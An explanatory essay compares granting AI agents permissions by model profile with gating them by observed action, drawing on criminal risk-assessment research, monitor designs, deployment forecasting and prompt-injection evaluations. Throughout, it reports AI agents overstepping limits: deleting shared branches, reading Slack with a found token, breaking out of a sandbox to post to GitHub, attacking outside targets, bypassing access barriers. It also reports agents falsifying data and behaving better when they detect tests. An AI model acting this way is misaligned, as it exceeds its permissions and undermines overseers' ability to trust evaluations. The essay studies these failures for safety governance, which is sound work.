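# Should AI agents be given permissions by model profile or by observed action?

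## What does it mean to gate an AI agent by profile or by action?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages, query databases and, in some businesses, move money. Someone has to decide which of those things it may do. They can base the decision on what is already known about the model, such as who made it and how it did in tests, or on each action as the agent proposes it or carries it out. People in criminal justice have argued over a similar choice for decades.

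A case from software development shows how the two approaches differ. Programmers keep separate lines of work on a project, called branches, with copies on their own computers and on a shared team server. A user of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, asked it to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the case from the company's incident log, explains that Anthropic's current system would block that command because the request was vague, nobody could undo the deletion, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

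A rule based on the model's profile would have determined whether to allow the deletion before the user typed anything. Suppose the organisation lets a model delete things from the shared server if it comes from an approved developer and has passed a set of tests for careful conduct. If the model meets that standard, the rule allows this deletion and every other one in the session, because it does not depend on what the user asked for. If the model does not meet it, the agent cannot delete anything there, even a single branch that the user has named and wants deleted. A rule based on the action would compare this command with the user's request and block it, whichever model had issued it. If the user had named the branches and the server, the rule would probably have allowed the same command.

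### Permissions, profiles and monitors

The usual unit of judgment is the tool call, a single request by the agent to use a tool. Older automation made its calls in an order set by a programmer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model deciding their kind, order and number as it runs. The same agent may act differently when it repeats a task, so nobody can inspect in advance exactly what it will do.

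A permission is a standing authorisation to make a particular kind of tool call, such as writing to one folder or sending mail outside the company. A gate is a rule or system that determines whether an agent may hold a permission or take a given action.

A profile gate grants or denies permissions based on the model profile, which is what people know about a model before it acts. The profile consists of provenance and evaluation results. Provenance covers who made the model, where, from which earlier models and data, and with how much computation. Evaluation results come from tests of the model's abilities or conduct outside ordinary use.

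OpenAI gates its own models by profile. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model whose abilities reach the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards during development as well for a model that reaches the Critical level. In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments of a coming model, Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it had Critical ability in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures that followed, including restricted network and tool access and a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. OpenAI took these measures because of test results. Astra was not involved that summer when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. By September, further testing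 had put Astra at Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a release in which only a group of testers would at first get access for advanced cybersecurity work.

An action gate depends on an action monitor, a system that judges what an agent does or proposes to do, either while it works or from its logs afterwards. In coding tools, the monitor was at first the user, who was asked to approve each command. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic's auto mode gives much of this job to a classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the next call may run.

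### Stopping an action and finding it afterwards

A monitor that checks a call before it runs can prevent harm, while one that reviews the logs can only discover the harm and limit what follows. In the case of the branches, a blocking monitor would have stopped the deletion. A log review would have found it only afterward, and the team would have had to look for a backup. Developers use both, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers.

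Checks made after an action vary a good deal in how late they come. When monitoring its own training runs and tests, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something worrying, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Together the two limits allow about an hour, which is a long time for software. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) accordingly describes its layered monitoring as a way to let responders step in before an incident escalates, which is a more modest aim than preventing one.

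The delay can be worth accepting because a slower check can be a better one. In plans from October 2024, published alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic wanted real-time classifiers for immediate filtering and a second set that would run afterwards, which could use much more computation without keeping the user waiting. In one version, a small, inexpensive model would scan everything and trigger a stronger one when something looked suspicious.

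Some monitors fall in between. For Astra, OpenAI described classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions during a task and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. A person using the model in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then have to review the action before the task continues. Such a monitor prevents harm if it is faster than the agent, and otherwise only cuts the harm short.

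### Why compare agents with defendants?

Courts and police have long judged by both action and profile. In a criminal trial, the judge or jury decides whether the defendant committed a particular act. At a bail hearing, the judge uses the defendant's record and circumstances to predict what they are likely to do if released. An officer who interrupts a burglary responds to an act, while a department that sends extra patrols to a district because software forecasts crime there responds to the district's profile.

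When a court expresses its forecast as a number and later records what happened, researchers can count the mistakes and argue about which ones matter most. AI agents have no record of comparable length. A mistaken score can deprive a defendant of months of liberty, while an agent only loses a permission, but the mistakes are counted the same way.

Risk assessment instruments are statistical tools that score a person's chance of reoffending or missing court. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes their use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. One of them, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age, history of misconduct and some other factors to score three risks: a conviction for any new crime, a conviction for a new violent crime, and failure to appear in court. A set of rules turns the scores into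 recommended conditions of release, which are stricter for higher scores, but the judge may disregard the recommendation. Two of the three scores forecast convictions, which the authorities record and which are not quite the same as what people do.

The attraction is partly consistency. Brookings cites a simulation by Jung and colleagues, set in a jurisdiction where some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90%. In the simulation, following a two-item checklist, covering the defendant's age and number of earlier failures to appear, would have led to 30% fewer people being detained, with no corresponding rise in misconduct before trial. Real judges, though, do not always follow the checklist. After one North Carolina county adopted the Public Safety Assessment, release rates rose while misconduct stayed level, but a study of risk assessment in Kentucky found only limited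 evidence that it reduced incarceration.

### Counting the mistakes

Any gate can go wrong by stopping something harmless or by letting through something harmful. Imagine a monitor that judges 1,000 tool calls, 40 of which would do harm. These counts are invented:

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and blocked | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Let through | 8 | 912 | 920 |
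| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the harmful outcome is in the group being judged, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless calls that the monitor blocks, here 48 of 960, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful calls that it lets through, here 8 of 40, or 20%. Anthropic measures its classifier by the last two rates, defined the same way.

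Positive predictive value is the share of flagged calls that are harmful, which here is 32 of 80, or 40%. The other 60% are false alarms, even though the monitor blocks only 5% of harmless calls. That 5% is the false positive rate, a share of all harmless calls, and a manager could easily mistake it for the share of alarms that are false.

Calibration applies to gates that give a risk score, not just a yes or no. Scores are calibrated if they match how often harm occurs, so that about 40 in 100 of the calls scored at 40% are harmful. If the monitor in the table scored each of the 80 calls it flagged at 40%, those scores would be calibrated. If it scored them at 90% instead, it would block the same calls and every rate above would stay the same, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would think the risk was more than twice as high as it is.

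The table also works for a profile gate, with models in place of tool calls. A "harmful" model is one that would do harm if given the permission, and a flagged model is one that is denied it. Each entry matters more than it does for a monitor, because a profile gate that clears a harmful model lets through everything the model goes on to do with the permission, rather than a single harmful call. An organisation may also assess only a few models a year, compared with many thousands of tool calls, which makes the error rates of its profile gate much harder to measure.

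### A difference of degree

Evaluation results record what a model did under test conditions, much as a defendant's record lists the earlier acts that came to light. A profile gate therefore also relies on observed behaviour, though that behaviour is older and comes from a different setting. An action monitor also relies on generalisations. It blocks a mass deletion because such deletions tend to do harm, without direct evidence that this one will. The Claude Code classifier has more than twenty default rules of this kind, including rules against overwriting shared history and switching off logs.

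Eric Loomis raised the same point in court after a Wisconsin sentencing that involved a risk assessment tool called COMPAS. He argued that his sentence was not individual because the score reflected the tendencies of a group. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 2016 because the judge had not relied on COMPAS alone. Brookings notes that judges also learn from past cases, so a prediction about one person rests on the behaviour of similar people whether a judge or a tool makes it.

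Kaptein and colleagues offer a way to place the different gates on one scale. They treat a policy as a function with four inputs, which returns the probability that the next action would break the policy:

risk of violation = f(which agent, steps taken so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

Ordinary access control, under which an agent either may or may not send email, is the special case that ignores the steps taken so far. On the same scale, a pure profile gate uses the least information, only which agent it is and what kind of permission is at stake. The paper gives an example of what a gate can miss by ignoring earlier steps. Reading a database is innocuous, but a database read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak, and inspecting either step alone will not reveal it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors hold positions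 at Kyvvu, a vendor, so it is more useful for laying out the options than as evidence that a gate with more inputs makes fewer mistakes.

Working systems mix the two. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, a closed-off area with fixed limits, and needed no approval. A separate reviewing agent judged the 720 that would have crossed the sandbox's boundary, and refused 7. Limits set in advance thus settled more than nine in ten actions without the reviewing agent. In Anthropic's Claude Code, too, fixed rules for denying a call or asking the user apply before the classifier does.

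A model's profile can also determine how closely it is monitored. OpenAI already required monitoring of training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models used tools. Once it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of that model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by the time Astra was released on September 3, the company had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use and was also monitoring all tool use by Astra's outside customers.

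## How well do test results predict what an agent will do in use?

OpenAI can withhold a new model from its own engineers because of how the model behaved in a test. That makes sense only if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, which criminologists call predictive validity. Researchers have measured this for AI agents only recently and only a few times, and models have meanwhile become good at detecting tests.

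### From a test to a permission

Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to let an agent make purchases on its own. It worries about unauthorised spending, so it builds scenarios in which an agent could easily do that, runs the agent through them many times and measures how often it spends without authorisation. If the rate is below a limit set in advance, the agent gets the permission.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the rates at which models made unauthorised transactions in tests. Testers gave the models tasks in workplace software for email, sales and project management. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. The rate was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and 6.8% for Astra. When the models also received a written policy on which actions need the user's approval, the rates fell to 7.4% for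 Sol and 4.3% for Astra. If the limit for granting permission were 5%, Astra would qualify only with the policy, and Sol would not qualify even then.

That limit depends on how much unauthorised spending the organisation will accept in return for the agent's work, so no measurement can determine it. OpenAI deliberately made the scenarios hard, so the 4.3% rate is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how many real purchases will go wrong.

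Tests for dangerous abilities follow similar steps, but they measure what a model can do when testers try to draw those abilities out, not what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts from scenarios of severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, and uses automated tests as stand-ins for the abilities involved. A score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a higher risk tier. Staff then weigh other evidence, including attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. As under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company holds back a model that still carries too much risk until further safeguards are in place. It treats a one-off result as a lower bound on ability, since people may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also uses low scores on some tests to help rule out a dangerous ability, which is safe only if the testers tried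 hard to elicit it.

Test results can lead to permissions that depend on the user as well as the model. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It released the model in two forms. Fable, which anyone can use, has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

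### The record of criminal risk scores

The usual measure of predictive validity is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(score of a harmful case > score of a harmless case), with ties counting as half

Suppose three models that later did harm had scored 9, 6 and 3 on a risk test, and two harmless models had scored 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a harmful model with a harmless one. The harmful model has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 3 against 5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect test would give 1.

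The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, which is useful when people disagree about where to set it. But it measures only how well an instrument ranks cases, so an instrument with a high AUC may still be badly calibrated.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) collects results from criminal justice. One review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another, of nine sentencing instruments, found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75, so some of the extremes probably came from small samples. An older analysis of 68 studies in thirteen countries reported averages of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. An instrument with an AUC of 0.7 puts about three pairs in ten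 in the wrong order, so its scores are weak evidence about any one person, though they are useful for describing a group.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence is weaker than people sometimes assume. Very few validation studies report calibration. Most use new arrests or convictions as the outcome, which depend on the amount of policing as well as on what people do, and many crimes are never recorded. The reviewers trust studies of missed court dates more, since these have less of this problem. They conclude that nobody can yet say with confidence which instrument predicts best, or how well an instrument would work outside the setting where it was studied. Their article reviews the research selectively, and most of that research comes from the United States.

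With so few AI models to assess, researchers have instead compared a model's forecast rate of misbehaviour with its rate after release.

### Replaying real conversations

The most thorough comparison comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The team used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same checks on real traffic to measure how accurate the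 forecasts were.

The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after its release. They studied the other releases in hindsight.

The replayed conversations predicted changes in fault rates better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Among faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual tests did so in 7 of 13, about as often as chance would. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast at 15 or 6.67.

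However, a much simpler method did nearly as well on GPT-5.4, which was to assume that it would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The replay came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Where behavior changed substantially, the replay came closer in 8 of 11 categories. Forecasts matter most in those categories, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

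Williams and colleagues made their largest forecasting error on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, rather than to changes in what users asked for. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict users.

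The study covers chat much better than it covers agents. Its main forecasts leave out business customers, Codex and conversations with attached files. Agent sessions are also harder to replay, because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls and it is risky to let an untested model make them on live systems. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. When a judging model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real work inside OpenAI. That comparison tested the simulator on a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting how a new one will behave.

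OpenAI used the method on Astra before its release, with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

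In 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged neither model at the highest level, misconduct as part of a wider plan. This is somewhat reassuring, but a standard rule of thumb is that when nothing happens in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a company whose agents did 1,000 tasks a day would see such a case about every 18 days. If the monitor missed any cases, the true rate could be higher still.

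An organisation that buys a model cannot easily repeat this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot see the developer's real traffic. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. The forecasts' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but it would be a weak basis for giving an agent access to the company's bank account.

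Test results can depend as much on the scenario as on the method. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest puzzles from a hacking benchmark and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave Astra hard hacking problems, in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra would have passed a permission check based on OpenAI's test but could well have failed one based on the Institute's.

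### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. They can also search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for remarks about tests or grading. Williams and colleagues did both with GPT-5.2:

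| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

The model recognised ordinary coding and mathematics tests almost as reliably as it did the tests for scheming. Many of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

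Newer models mention tests more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra made them in 50.6% of samples. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

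Counting remarks misses whatever the model does not write down, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words. The company also has an investigator review each test transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how far, or in which direction, awareness shifted those choices. The objection is a good one, because readers need that information to correct the test results.

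The correction would be simple if the numbers were known. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in half of its tests and in 5% of its real work, it will misbehave in 6% of the tests and 9.6% of the real work. If it recognised every test, its measured rate would be 2%, and its profile would understate the rate in real work almost fivefold.

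One small experiment suggests that gaps of this size are possible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single scenario, and peralice describes the findings as tentative.

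Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use, because it may behave carelessly when it thinks nothing in the environment is real. The UK's AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained Astra's simulated attacks. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do with real ones.

Developers have several partial responses to models recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic has sometimes held results back. It said it did not report one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in full because the model often recognised the scenarios and the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals of awareness of being tested to see how the model would behave. Anthropic also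 encourages its models to act the same whether or not they think someone is watching. That would solve the problem if it worked, but deliberate training can also teach a model to pass tests.

OpenAI's replays avoid many of the obvious cues that a model is being tested, but this advantage may be shrinking. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When the company excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, at least the kind of awareness that appears in writing.

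### Why a profile goes out of date

Criminologists distinguish static risk factors from dynamic ones. Age at first arrest is static because nothing a person does later can change it. Current employment is dynamic because people find and lose jobs. A score built on dynamic factors can reflect changes in a person's circumstances, but only if someone keeps it up to date.

A model's provenance is static in this sense. Its test results describe behavior that can change, even though the results look static once published.

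The most obvious change between testing and use is a new version of the model. In an OpenAI test of whether models respect barriers such as "access denied" messages, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An organisation that used Sol's profile for Astra would be far too strict, and one that used Astra's profile for Sol would be too lax.

A model's behaviour also changes while it is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of the typical fault varied more during one model's time in use than it changed when the next model arrived, although the biggest changes tended to come with new models. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, may account for some of this variation. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals stated in the system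 prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. In the purchasing example, a written approval policy in the prompt cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths.

New tools make new kinds of misconduct possible. For example, no test without a browser could have revealed calculator hacking. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, changes the model itself, so a company that fine-tunes a model it has bought is no longer using the model the developer tested.

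Tests can miss behaviour that appears on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had put into limited internal use. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for submissions on the public site GitHub. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work to GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, which it says kept the model aligned for longer. It restored limited access only after adding closer monitoring.

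Each test result needs a label listing the model version, system prompt, tools and task length it covers, and a change to any of these is a reason to test again. Retesting is expensive, and a business that adjusts its prompts every week will not rerun every test each time, but it can at least repeat those that bear on its riskiest permissions.

### What is worth finding out beforehand

Despite these faults, a test can be run before the model has access to anything. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra would attack other people's software, and the test harmed no one's software because other models simulated every tool call. An action monitor could have detected this behavior only when Astra attempted a real attack, which the monitor might not have stopped.

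This matters most for harms that are rare and severe. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a one in ten chance of containing a case. OpenAI therefore keeps its deliberately difficult tests alongside the replays. These tests are bad at predicting how often a failure will happen, but they can put a model in the situation where it would be most worrying. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway an election, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. Relying on monitoring would be riskier for help with a biological weapon, because the first real case could be a disaster.

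## Does a model's origin indicate risk or only stand in for it?

A buyer often knows where a model came from before anyone has tested it. A company can ban models from a certain country, and a government can impose extra requirements on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Such rules are easy to apply, but how well they work depends on whether and why a model's origin predicts harm.

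### Causes, stand-ins and faulty records

A proxy feature predicts harm only because it correlates with something that causes harm. One way to spot a proxy is to imagine changing the feature and leaving everything else alone. Suppose someone edits a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The edit causes risk, because undoing it would bring the refusals back. Now suppose that models from one country are easier to trick because developers there spend less on safety training. Knowing the country would help a buyer guess which models are easy to trick, but moving a developer's headquarters abroad would not make its models harder to trick.

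Label bias is the error that arises when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. For example, if a court's data show new arrests rather than new offences, a feature may predict arrests without predicting offences.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people on release, and 300 people in each reoffend. Police catch 60% of the offenders in the first district and 30% in the second, so the records show 180 rearrests in the first and 90 in the second. A tool that learns from these records will score residents of the first district as twice as risky, although the reoffending rate is the same in both. Checking the scores against next year's arrests will not reveal the mistake if police keep catching offenders at the same rates, and more data will only make the wrong figure more precise.

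A company could make the same mistake with agents by counting every blocked tool call as harmful. A model that happened to work under a strict monitor would then have a worse record than one under a lax monitor.

### Neighbourhoods, jobs and arrests

Many features used in risk assessment instruments may be proxies. Slobogin's *Principles of Risk Assessment* lists several in OxRec, a tool that predicts violent reoffending after prison. They include unemployment before prison, low income, never having married, and neighbourhood deprivation, which is calculated from local rates of crime, divorce, migration and welfare. The designers chose these features purely on statistical grounds. People can't lower their neighbourhood score by behaving better, because it depends on how others live. The law professor Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that several variables of this kind raise serious constitutional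 concerns, and that the instruments benefit the public too little to justify using them.

Dropping such features leaves an instrument relying on criminal history, which has its own problems. Bernard Harcourt, in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, argued that prior record had become a proxy for race because American police and courts had given so many more Black people a record. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp disagreed in 2016 after studying an instrument that federal probation officers use. They found no evidence that biased records were predicting biased later police decisions, and concluded that criminal history is not a proxy for race. Slobogin notes that they did not distinguish between the offences in a person's history. This matters because drug arrests may depend much more on where police look than robbery arrests do.

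Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) argues that the problem lies in prediction itself. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any forecast of arrests, whether by a judge or a formula, will project the same pattern forward. Deleting race from the inputs does not help, because the pattern is in the arrests being predicted.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how much a risk-scoring tool gains from using more features. Using data on Florida defendants whom COMPAS had scored, they measured accuracy as the share of yes-or-no predictions that matched arrest records two years later. COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time and a simple statistical model with seven features 66.6%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that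 a model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, reached 67%. The two-feature model also had much the same disputed pattern of errors by race as COMPAS. People recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, averaged 62%.

COMPAS has 137 factors available to it, according to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, but the evidence does not show that 135 of them are useless. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS gathers many facts about changeable circumstances but uses relatively few of them in its risk score. The experiment therefore could not determine what those facts would have added.

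Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) came closer to an answer in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They reproduced the original result, then examined data from a different risk-assessment tool that recorded ten more risk factors, including employment, education and substance use. The extra factors hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. With or without them, almost nobody's estimated risk was above 50%, so the best prediction was nearly always "no". But the extra factors did help a statistical model rank people by risk. In a group where 9% returned to prison, the half that the model ranked as riskier contained 80% of those who returned, compared with 58% when people ranked the same group using the same factors.

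An organisation that sends model developers a long provenance questionnaire can run the same check to see whether the extra answers improve its ranking of models.

### What it costs to remove a feature

Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, also objected that it counted being male against him. The Wisconsin court replied that a tool that ignored sex would "misclassify both genders." Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women reoffend, and a tool has no data on any individual, including their sex. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, it would give everyone a risk of 30%. That would overstate each woman's risk by half, and women would lose liberty as a result.

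Slobogin makes a broader version of this argument. A risk instrument that used only past crimes would probably be much less accurate, and it would treat people with very different risks alike. Slobogin would never use race, and would use other features unrelated to crime only if they appreciably improve prediction. By that standard, an instrument could probably keep age and sex but might have to drop employment, marital status and neighbourhood. Slobogin also prefers dynamic factors, such as drug abuse, because they show what might reduce the risk.

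The standard carries over to models. Once the test results are in, an organisation can ask whether origin still changes the forecast:

P(harm | test results, origin) compared with P(harm | test results)

If models from different origins are equally risky, the organisation loses nothing by ignoring origin. Otherwise, ignoring it will cause more mistakes, even if origin is only a proxy for risk. Judging people by their group can offend their dignity, but that concern hardly applies to software. Banning models from a whole country does, however, penalise careful developers for the carelessness of others there.

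### Country and developer

The best public evidence on country of origin comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly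 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The measurements support the conclusion that DeepSeek's models at the time were easy to hijack. That is narrower than the US commerce secretary's claim, quoted in the announcement, that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

A model from a second Chinese developer did much better ten months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on an agent handling simulated emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other models whose weights anyone can download, though not as long as the closed American ones. A buyer who had generalized from the DeepSeek result to all Chinese models would have misjudged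 GLM-5.2.

Even the remaining gap may have little to do with China. CAISI tested the American models as customers get them, with the developers' extra safeguards switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra safeguards, because a company that downloaded them would probably do the same. The comparison is useful to a buyer choosing between these two arrangements, but it is poorly suited to finding the cause of the gap because the two groups differed in country, in safeguards and in whether the weights were public. A better experiment would test open-weight models from both countries with the same safeguards.

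A public competition avoided some of these problems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could target a model because of its origin. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both American models. None of the models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did worse than Gemini.

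The contest is an imperfect ranking because participants chose which models to attack, most models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off while Gemini's stayed on, and several of the developers helped design the scenarios. But country of origin can't easily explain a seventeenfold difference between models from the same country. Greater capability did not reliably protect models either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on the more robust ones.

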